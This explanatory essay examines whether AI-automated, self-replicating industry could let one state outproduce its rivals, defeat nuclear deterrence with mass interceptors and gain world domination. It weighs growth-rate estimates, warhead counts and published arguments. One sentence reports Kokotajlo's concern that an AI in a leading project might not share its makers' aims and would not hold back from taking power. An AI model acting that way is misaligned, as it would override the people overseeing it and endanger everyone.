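# Self-replicating machine industry, missile defence and decisive strategic advantage

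## The scenario and the premises it depends on

Some writers on artificial intelligence and security argue that one state could dominate all the others through manufacturing. If AI systems and robots can do all the work of mining, generating power and building factories, the size of a country's industry no longer depends on the size of its workforce, and its factories can build more factories. The first state to reach this point might outproduce the rest of the world, turn the output into weapons, and build enough missile interceptors that it no longer has to fear nuclear retaliation. It could then impose its will on every other state by war or the threat of war.

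This is one of two routes by which advanced AI might upset the balance of power. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, describes both. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems. Or it might raise industrial productivity so much that wealth and power shift to the country that built it. Nobody can say what the wonder weapon would be, so the industrial route is easier to examine. It relies mostly on very large numbers of things that already exist in some form, so one can ask how fast a state could build them, how many it would need, and what its rivals would be doing in the meantime.

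### The sequence of events

In this scenario, one country, the first mover, is the first to have AI and machines that can run and expand industry without human labour. It begins with a modest number of factory nodes, which are units of computers, power supply, machine tools and robots that can together build more such units. Automated mines supply the metal, and automated crews build the power plants. At first the nodes buy some parts from the ordinary economy. The network's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it makes itself. Once closure is close to 100 per cent, the network is a self-replicating industry, whose growth is no longer limited by outside suppliers or workers. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double its productive capacity. If the machines also get better at making machines, the doubling time shrinks and growth accelerates. Writers on the subject call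 this an industrial explosion.

For some years the nodes mostly make more nodes. If the number of nodes doubles every year, each node switched to making weapons at the start means about a thousand fewer nodes ten years later, so a patient first mover waits to build weapons. But rivals may then notice the factories well before there are any interceptors to protect them.

Eventually the state uses part of its output to make interceptors, sensors and unmanned aircraft, ships and ground forces. It then either attacks its rival or threatens to attack unless the rival gives way. In an attack, its forces first destroy as many of the rival's nuclear weapons as they can find. The rival launches whatever is left, the interceptors stop nearly all of it, and the unmanned forces invade. If the state only threatens, the rival's government works out that a war would go this way and submits.

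### Having the advantage and using it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the first mover's position in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A state can have this advantage without ever using it.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, distinguishes being able to gain such an advantage from choosing to do so. He supposes that AI makes the future resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, and he puts the chance that a single project could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, "if they so choose", at 30 per cent or more. A group might, for example, be able to take over the world but decline to, and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban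 on unauthorised AI projects. He worries more about an AI system in the leading project that does not share its makers' aims and would not hold back.

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial precedent. The United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own weapons, and it is debatable whether it could have done so on terms it would have accepted. This points to a complication in the definition, which is that a country may hold the advantage without knowing it. No government can test a missile defence against a thousand real warheads, so it might have one that works and still have good reason to doubt it.

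### Five premises

For the sequence to end in conquest, five things have to be true.

1. Industry copies itself fast. Machines can do nearly all the work of making more machines, and the doubling time is short compared with the years that governments normally take to build up their forces.
2. The lead lasts. No rival, and no coalition of rivals, builds an industry of the same kind before the first mover has turned its own into weapons.
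3. Output becomes conquest and control. Machines in large enough numbers can beat the rival's conventional forces and then hold what they have taken, including a population that does not want them there.
4. Nuclear retaliation is blocked or bearable. The first mover can destroy the rival's weapons before launch, or intercept them afterwards, or live with the damage from those that arrive.
5. The leader is sure enough to act. The people who decide believe premises 3 and 4 strongly enough to stake their own cities on them.

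If the first four hold, the first mover has a decisive strategic advantage. The fifth is about using it.

If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is about 17 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a chain of individually plausible steps can be less convincing than it sounds. Estimating each premise independently of the others and multiplying would be a mistake, because the premises are connected. A very short doubling time, for example, makes almost every later step easier.

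The connection between the first two premises is simple enough to write down. Suppose that two countries' industries grow with the same doubling time *T*, that they start from the same size, and that the first mover starts earlier by a time *L*. Until one of them runs short of ore, energy or land, the first mover stays ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

A one-year lead gives the leader twice its rival's capacity if capacity doubles every year, and about four thousand times as much if it doubles every month. The length of a lead therefore means little unless the doubling time is also known.

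### Nuclear deterrence

The scenario depends most on premise 4, because nuclear weapons already let much weaker states hold off stronger ones. To deter an opponent is to keep it from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. With nuclear weapons, the expected loss is cities, so deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. A counterforce strike aims to remove that ability by destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them.

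The United States and Russia spread their nuclear weapons over land, sea and air so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. On land, intercontinental ballistic missiles sit in silos, whose locations the other side knows, or move on mobile launchers, which are harder to track. A government can fire these missiles within minutes, so if it detects an attack in time, it can launch them before the attacking warheads land. This is called launch on warning. Submarines carry missiles at sea, where they are very hard to find. Bombers are slow, and vulnerable on the ground, but they can take off during an alert and be recalled.

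*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, gives the most recent estimates of how many warheads these forces held in January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes these and the stored warheads that a state could still bring into use.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
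|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

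For the scenario, how the deployed weapons are divided among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers matters more than the totals. On Kristensen and Korda's figures, the United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, about 970 warheads on submarines and about 300 weapons at bomber bases. About 12 of its 14 missile submarines are in service at any time. Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Britain relies on submarines alone and keeps one at sea with about 40 warheads aboard. Worldwide, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

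In most versions of the argument, the rival is China. It still seems to store the great majority of its warheads apart from their missiles. But it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the US Department of Defense believes that it is preparing to launch on warning. According to the department's 2025 report, which Kristensen and Korda cite, Chinese satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though 1,000 would still be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile.

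Any of these numbers could rise. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Both countries have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now, and warheads in storage to put on them. A first mover that sized its defence to today's count could therefore face a larger arsenal even if its rival built no new weapons.

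The count does allow premise 4 to be a little more exact. If a rival has *N* warheads, a counterforce strike destroys a share *d* of them, and a share *ℓ* of the rest gets past the defence (the leakage), then the number that arrive is

$$N(1-d)\,\ell$$

Russia has roughly 1,600 warheads on its missiles. If a strike destroyed 90 per cent of them and the defence stopped 95 per cent of the rest, about eight would get through. Both percentages are invented and favour the attacker. The calculation also leaves out bombers and anything else that does not arrive on a ballistic missile. Whether eight nuclear explosions would deter a government depends on what it regards as unacceptable damage, the level of expected harm at which it would rather not attack.

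### Conquest and coercion

A state with a second-strike capability is hard to coerce as well as to conquer. A state threatening it would have to be willing to carry out the threat, and would lose its own cities if it did. A larger arsenal does not remove this problem. In 1962 the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, recalls in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that the United States still had to withdraw its missiles from Turkey to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

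A war of conquest requires all five premises, but coercion alone requires only a weaker set. It still requires the first two, because without a large and lasting lead in production the first mover has nothing to threaten its rival with. It requires only part of the third, because the first mover must be able to do grave harm and check that the rival complies, but does not have to occupy cities or govern anyone.

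The fourth and fifth premises change in a confrontation without war. Success then depends on whether the rival's government believes that the defence works and that the first mover's leaders would go through with the attack, whereas in a war it matters whether the defence actually works. A bluff could therefore succeed where a war would have been a disaster. A first mover with a good defence might also get nothing from its threats, because the rival did not believe that the defence worked.

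How much coercion can achieve also depends on the demand. A government might concede a disputed island to avoid a small chance of ruin. But a government that handed over its nuclear weapons and accepted foreign control would lose much of what it would lose in a defeat, so it has little reason to yield to a threat it only partly believes. World domination by coercion therefore requires premise 4 to hold nearly as strongly as world domination by war does, and the victim must also be convinced of it beforehand.

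### Where the idea came from

The argument predates the present interest in AI and goes back to writing on molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building goods atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers, which could also build copies of themselves. Eric Drexler made the idea widely known in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, includes a story in which Japan, Europe and the United States race for the technology. Their strategists keep finding ways the leader could make a safe pre-emptive move against all its opponents. Even a "leak-proof missile shield" begins to look practical, given much better technology and a thousandfold cost advantage in building military equipment. The passage does not connect the shield with machines that copy themselves.

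Gubrud made that connection six years later in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which may be the earliest explicit statement of it. He starts with the traditional objection that a defence against nuclear missiles has to be nearly perfect, since a single warhead that gets through can do unacceptable damage. He then sets out premise 4, arguing that replicating assemblers would permit the production of small, capable interceptors "in almost any required number". Together with deep shelters for the population and counterforce weapons, these could let an advanced power disarm even the United States of his day without suffering for it. The paper also outlines the AI version, since Gubrud expects the same instability from any military production system that advanced AI has fully automated. But he thought it implausible that any nation would get so far ahead (premise 2), and he doubted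 that politicians would have the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal (premise 5).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more confident. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) brought the argument to a wide audience, with robot factories in place of assemblers. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claims that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces from inside the country, and better targeting could improve missile defence. If there is an industrial explosion, factories could also build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and a lead of months might be enough. He concedes that nobody knows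 the limits of science or what frictions could slow progress.

Aschenbrenner's evidence for what a technological lead can do is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own in a hundred-hour ground war. For missile defence he cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, in which he says the defenders intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. Neither case gives much support to premise 4. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Many of the weapons in the Iranian attack were slow drones and none was nuclear, whereas if 1 per cent of Russia's missile warheads got through, there would be 16 nuclear explosions. Gubrud had already objected that the Gulf War, as a victory over an outnumbered country with older technology, is no guide to a war between rough equals. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that he is not describing equals,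 but then the Gulf War only illustrates what happens if premise 2 is true and is not evidence for premise 2 itself.

The interceptor figure is easier to check. Russia has 532 launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea, so two thousand interceptors for each missile would come to about a million, which fits the "millions of missile interceptors" that *Situational Awareness* mentions elsewhere. The growth rate is less settled. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year is about 14 times larger after a decade, and one growing at 90 per cent is about 600 times larger. At the 30 per cent rate, a country that spent the same share of its output on interceptors at the same cost could buy 14 times as many each year by the end of the decade, still far short of thousands for every missile. It would have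 to make them far more cheaply or spend a much larger share of its output on them. Gubrud had in mind assemblers that might copy themselves in fifteen minutes, and at that speed only the supply of materials and energy would limit them. Factories built of steel and concrete would take much longer to copy themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, are among those who have since tried to estimate how much longer.

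## How fast machine industry could copy itself

The scenario's first premise is that factories can make more factories. At present, hardly any factory makes much of its own equipment. A car plant buys its presses, its robot arms and the chips inside them from other firms, which buy from others. The smallest system that copies itself today is something like a whole industrial economy, including its workers. A network of factory nodes would have to copy itself without workers.

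To copy itself, machine industry must first mine ore, refine it into steel, aluminium and copper, and build power stations to run everything else. Machine tools cut the metal into parts, including parts for other machine tools. Motors need wire, magnets and special steels. Sensors and computer chips need extremely pure materials and factories that have little in common with a machine shop. Robots then have to assemble everything, put up the buildings and keep it all in repair. Much of the work left to people in a highly automated plant is replacing worn tools and finding out why a machine has stopped.

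### Closure

Suppose a network makes 95 per cent of what it needs and buys the other 5 per cent, so that its closure *c* is 0.95. If the outside world can supply an amount *M* of the bought parts each year, the network's yearly output *Y* cannot rise above

$$Y_{\max} = \frac{M}{1-c}$$

which here is 20 times *M*. At first this ceiling may be a long way off. A small network that uses a thousandth of the world's precision bearings could double about ten times before it was buying all of them. From then on it could grow only as fast as the supply of bearings. If their makers expand by 3 per cent a year, a network that used to double every year now takes about 23 years to double. Raising closure from 95 to 99 per cent lifts the ceiling fivefold, which at one doubling a year buys a little over two years.

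The economists Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to tasks in a model of automation. Every task in the model is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. They call the tasks that limit total output "weak links".

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks weak links matter less than this suggests. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he supposes that people must still do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. He expects that someone will have automated the last task by then. This argument is strong when the missing input is ordinary labour, but weaker when it is a machine that only one firm knows how to build. For example, a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines that print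 the most advanced chips, and retraining workers would not replace it quickly. Other governments could also withhold an input like that.

### The growth rule

For a network close to full closure, a short formula gives the speed of growth. Let *a* be the output that one unit of capital (machines, buildings, power plants) produces in a year after paying for materials. Let *s* be the share of that output that goes into building more capital, and *d* the share of the capital that wears out each year. The growth rate and the doubling time are then

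$$g = s\,a - d, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

If each unit of capital produces its own value in a year (*a* = 1), a tenth of it wears out (*d* = 0.1) and the network reinvests 90 per cent of its output (*s* = 0.9), then *g* is 0.8 and the network doubles in about 0.87 years. If the government takes more of the output for weapons, so that *s* falls to 0.5, doubling takes about 1.7 years. Over five years the first network grows about 55-fold and the second about 7-fold. Using a different method, Binder finds that an automated economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, almost the same as the second network.

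Machine industry grows only if *s* times *a* is larger than *d*. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the equivalent condition for robots, whose numbers grow only if they build new ones faster than old ones are retired. Durability therefore matters as much as output. A robot that lasted a week would have a *d* of about 52, and no plausible rate of production could make up for that.

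Economists call this kind of growth rule an AK model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that in the simplest AK model, capital has constant returns, so the thousandth factory adds as much output as the first. If any input is in fixed supply, that assumption fails and *a* falls as the network grows.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar describe as a rough research note, divides the growth into three stages.

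In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI watches them through wearable cameras and microphones, advises them and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar allow a factor of two for bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, three for running ordinary firms as well as the best, and another two for office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work. Together these would raise output roughly tenfold, "within a few years" according to the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion*. Multiplying the factors seems to overstate the gain. Well-run firms are productive partly because their workers are, so the first two factors overlap. Twice as many manual workers would also need more machines, or a second shift on the existing ones, to produce twice as much.

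In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

The note first compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. (The note prints billions for trillions, and its summary table inverts the ratio, but the reasoning is sound.) Round-the-clock working would shorten this, and the note suggests that better management by AI could cut it by a further factor of two to four. Its final estimate is a year or less. In the growth rule, the American figures give an *a* of about 0.48, so with 90 per cent reinvestment and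 10 per cent wear the doubling time is 2.1 years. The example with *a* = 1 therefore assumes that machines get twice as much out of a factory as people do now.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches a very good worker might do six times as much, or $240,000 worth. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a similar calculation and treats the result as a soft lower bound on growth, since outside investors would keep adding money until the only limit was how fast anyone could build robots. Davidson and Hadshar instead lengthen their estimate to between one and two years, because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Owners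 spread that cost over perhaps ten years, but an industry that doubles every year has to pay for the whole factory within the year. Savings on human office work bring the estimate back to about one year.

The estimate is less settled than the headline suggests, since the main text gives "on the order of a year" and the appendix ends with "a few years". In the scenario, industry would expand a thousandfold in a decade if it took one year to copy itself, but only tenfold if it took three.

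They also expect the growth to accelerate. In many industries, costs fall by a predictable amount each time production doubles. From records of this pattern, they judge that the stock of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first nine would take a little over five years instead of nine. The same arithmetic gives infinite output after six years, so some physical limit has to slow the growth before then.

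The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines much like Drexler's assemblers. Small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit. They choose animals with brains because bacteria, which are faster still, may be too simple to build complicated machines. These biological examples show that such speeds are possible, but they are little evidence of whether or when anyone could design the machines.

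### A check from the whole economy

Binder studies the second stage using US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Other tables show what equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. He uses both sets of tables to work out the mix of industries that could expand fastest if machines did all the work and all output went back into growth. His calculation leaves out trade, so it describes an economy with full closure.

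*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, published online, estimates growth rates between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, or doubling times between about 14 and 9 months. The slower figure assumes that factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and the faster one assumes that they never stop. Both allow for worse ores and the time it takes to build things, and neither assumes any new technology beyond automation.

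The tables show why estimates based on robots alone overstate how fast machine industry could grow. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy around it takes about a year to double. Robots are only a small part of the capital, and the doubling time is determined by the rest, which is buildings, power plants and heavy machinery.

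A real economy would also have to start from what it has now, which includes many shops and offices but few machine-tool factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how this mix would change. Machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity would grow more slowly, because the existing supply is large and power plants need so much capital. With plausible construction times, energy output takes four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second. A first mover should therefore expect several years of modest growth before rapid growth begins. In a simplified version of the model, a country that invests 13 per cent of its output in the automated sector doubles its total output in about five years, and one that invests only 0.1 per cent still does so in about twelve.

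### Shulman's argument from payback and biology

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, expects faster growth than this. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he breaks the economy into components and asks how soon each could produce as much as went into making it.

For energy, Shulman uses the payback time of solar panels, which is how long a panel must run to generate the energy used to make it. The best types take less than a year, and perhaps two-thirds of a year in a sunny desert. These figures spread the energy used to build the panel factory over all the panels it will ever make, which Shulman concedes a rapidly growing industry could not do. He expects better technology to more than make up for this, and thinks a doubling time of about a month is achievable. The payback figures come from published studies,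 but the one-month figure is his extrapolation, encouraged by the fall in the price of panels from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1 now.

Shulman's other evidence comes from living things. Using sunlight, cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer, and that an economy making computer chips is very complicated. Shulman answered that large animals grow slowly mainly because they have to find food and, if they are human, spend years learning. Farmers who give chickens unlimited feed get enormous birds in six weeks, and a trained AI can simply be copied. But chickens are a less helpful example than they look, because a farmed chicken has very low closure. People grow its feed, heat its shed and supply its water, and an industry that had to do all of that for itself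 would grow more slowly.

### Chips, ores, land, permits and construction

Chip plants are the most likely bottleneck. Shulman notes that TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, had sales of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. Even if its materials and staff had cost nothing, it would have needed nearly a year and a half of sales to pay for a second set of plants. He thinks buyers could bear far higher prices, since a $30,000 chip doing the work of someone paid $100 an hour earns back its price in 300 hours. As long as chips are a small part of the economy, higher prices would let chipmakers outbid other industries for machinery and skilled staff.

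A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry with such long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital and that a larger industry can make up for slow delivery, but he acknowledged that a broad category in his tables might hide a bottleneck. Another reader suggested that advanced lithography might be hard to expand, while production of older chips would be easy to expand. If so, the network could use older chips in its machine tools and reserve the advanced ones for AI.

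Ores are a fairly small constraint because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, but copper is a harder case. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need more than five billion tonnes of copper in all, close to everything geologists expect to find, and that the mines would need about three times as much capital per tonne. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and there is no shortage of aluminium or iron. Oil would run short before metals, since building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. (Binder wrote the appendices behind these estimates with heavy help from AI, and calls them less polished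 than the rest.) These estimates use world totals, but a first mover would have only the resources in its own territory and what others would sell it. Indonesia, for example, mines about 60 per cent of the world's nickel.

Land would not limit growth for a long time. By Shulman's figures, the Earth receives about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight and humanity uses about 10<sup>13</sup> watts. A country the size of China or the United States covers about 2 per cent of the planet's surface. If it captured a twentieth of the sunlight over that area, it would have around 20 times the energy the world uses now. Waste heat would eventually limit growth on Earth, because too many power plants of any kind would warm the planet directly.

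Permits badly slow construction in rich democracies, and hostile regulation made nuclear power uncompetitive in many countries. Shulman replies that no country lost the Cold War because it lacked civilian reactors, whereas a country that refused an industrial explosion might be unable to defend itself against one that allowed it. He also expects some places to compete for the business by relaxing their rules, as Dubai has done for other industries. Regulation is even less of an obstacle in this scenario, because the first mover is a state with a military reason to build. It issues the permits and buys the output, so it doesn't depend on consumer demand, though it might still face opposition from voters and courts.

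Construction time is the most stubborn of these limits. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains why such delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new capital takes a time *τ* to come into use, and the industry reinvests everything, the growth rate has to satisfy

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

where *a* is now output per unit of capital after wear. Without any delay, an industry with *a* = 1 doubles in about eight months, and one with *a* = 10 in about 25 days. With a delay of half a year, the doubling times become about twelve months and three months. Making the machines ten times as productive then speeds up growth by less than four times.

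Binder thinks that redesigning production for an economy without human workers, with no offices and with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Production processes make it hard to go faster, because concrete needs time to harden and a new chip plant needs time before most of its chips work. Doubling in days or weeks would take a different kind of industry, which is why Davidson and Hadshar associate such speeds only with nanotechnology.

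### When machines could do without people

All these estimates start from the day machines can do every job in the chain, and none includes a forecast of when that will be. Vasco Grilo made this complaint when introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed "very little about its likelihood".

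One reason for doubt is that physical skills may prove much harder to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which machines take over a mental task after about 11.5 years and a physical one after about 92 years. The gap follows from an assumption that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing, so the example is not evidence that such a difference exists.

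Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could become "self-sufficient" in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. A self-sufficient AI could keep running and expanding its own mines, power plants, chip factories and robots if every human died, which would be full closure with no human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

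Cotra and Lee disagree first about what is wrong with today's robots. Cotra thinks they mostly lack good enough brains, so rapid progress in AI would quickly make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are poor as well. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body heals itself and works for decades. He argues that a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is useless, however clever it is. He also points to delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still have not.

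Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to get the plants running again. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of work because chips are so profitable, and she expects later systems to be good at working things out by trial and error.

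Cotra and Lee also differ on how many people would still be needed just before machine industry became self-sufficient. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could fill the gaps among millions of robots. Lee says tens of millions, because the odd jobs that machines cannot do are scattered across the world's mines, forests and telephone poles. This matters less for the scenario than for the question they were debating, because a large state has tens of millions of workers and can direct them. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while people do the rest. By Binder's reasoning, that would let production grow between 20-fold and 100-fold before labour ran short. A first mover might therefore get most of what it wanted from an industry that Lee would not call self-sufficient, though it would still need workers with the right skills in the right places.

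### What robots do now

Binder says that, as of August 2026, the best general-purpose robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than people for decades, but someone has had to program every movement in advance. Cotra, the more optimistic of the two debaters, accepts that the thousands of humanoids now being made are not very useful. According to a late-2025 copy of IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, even the most successful makers had placed only a handful of robots with customers, in carefully controlled trials.

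Building more humanoid robots is the easier part. IEEE Spectrum estimates that a humanoid needs about as many components as four industrial arms, and the world installed around 500,000 arms in 2023, so the same supply chain could support about 125,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives a higher current ceiling of about 500,000 a year, or 30 times current output. The limit is the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Epoch expects the ceiling to rise only once new factories open. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* also finds that suppliers of many of the most critical parts are at an early stage.

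Costs should fall as production grows. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) started from a price of about $100,000 per robot and assumed that each doubling of production would cut costs by a fifth, as happened with solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production would then cut the price to about $10,000.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly production of useful humanoids doubles, which nobody has yet observed. Epoch AI's figures imply that current humanoid output is about 17,000 a year. To reach 100 million a year, output would have to double between 12 and 13 times. That would take until the late 2030s if it doubled every year, and nearly 40 years if it doubled every three years, the average Epoch gives for robots of all kinds. This range would cover much of the gap between Cotra's forecast and Lee's.

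A factory node would have to turn ore and electricity into the reducers, motors and chips of its successor, which is far beyond the work with laundry and cardboard boxes. There is no agreed measure of how close industry is to doing this. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain behind AI, from the mines to the data centres, and count the people it still depends on. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions.

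## Whether the first mover would stay ahead

A short doubling time helps whichever country has the factories. The scenario's second premise is that one country has far more of them than any other and keeps that lead until it has turned their output into weapons. Rivals have strong reasons to prevent that. They can copy the technology, pool their industries, withhold parts, or attack the factories before the advantage becomes overwhelming.

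### Leads in time and leads in output

A country can lead its rival in time, for example by two years, or in output, for example by producing four times as much. The earlier formula 2<sup>L/T</sup> converts a lead in time, *L*, into a lead in output when both industries start from the same size and double in the same time *T*. The table gives the result for several cases.

| Doubling time | Six months' start | One year's start | Two years' start |
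|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| One year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Six months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| One month | 64 | 4,096 | about 17 million |

As long as both industries double every year, the first mover will make four times as much as a rival that started two years later. That ratio will be the same after ten years, but the gap in tonnes of steel or numbers of aircraft will be enormous.

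The first mover's output could never reach 17 million times its rival's, because it would run out of room to grow. If each country's first network is a thousandth the size of present world industry, and each territory has enough energy for twenty times present world industry (roughly what Shulman's sunlight figures allow), then each network can grow 20,000-fold, which takes a little over 14 doublings. At monthly doubling, the first mover reaches its ceiling after 14 months. The rival starts in month 24, halves the ratio every month after that, and draws level in month 38. The first mover has more than a thousand times its rival's output from about month 10 to month 28, so a two-year start gives it a year and a half to use an overwhelming advantage.

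The rival might also start bigger or grow faster. If it converts eight times as many machine tools and power stations at the outset, it makes up three doublings at once. A follower that copies finished designs may avoid the first mover's mistakes and double in a shorter time. If the first mover doubles in a time *T*<sub>1</sub> and the follower in *T*<sub>2</sub>, the follower catches up after it has been growing for

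$$\frac{L\,T_2}{T_1-T_2}$$

If the first mover has a two-year start and doubles every twelve months while the follower doubles every nine, this comes to six years.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay uses military history to estimate how long a lead the first mover would need. He applies the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time, to states. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. His examples are mainly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead would be 0.3 to 3 years.

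He then argues that a single project could build up such a lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret ideas is ahead. Spies and leaks would reduce this lead, but he expects secrets to get out at about the present rate while research goes much faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

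The historical argument is at most suggestive. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and governing a continent takes more than a ship that can sink an older fleet. He also notes that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted, so the lead that mattered was the one over the next strongest power. His estimates also leave little margin. He thinks spying might cut the leader's advantage to six months, which at the speeds he assumes equals only 5 to 50 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. For six months to equal thirty years, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

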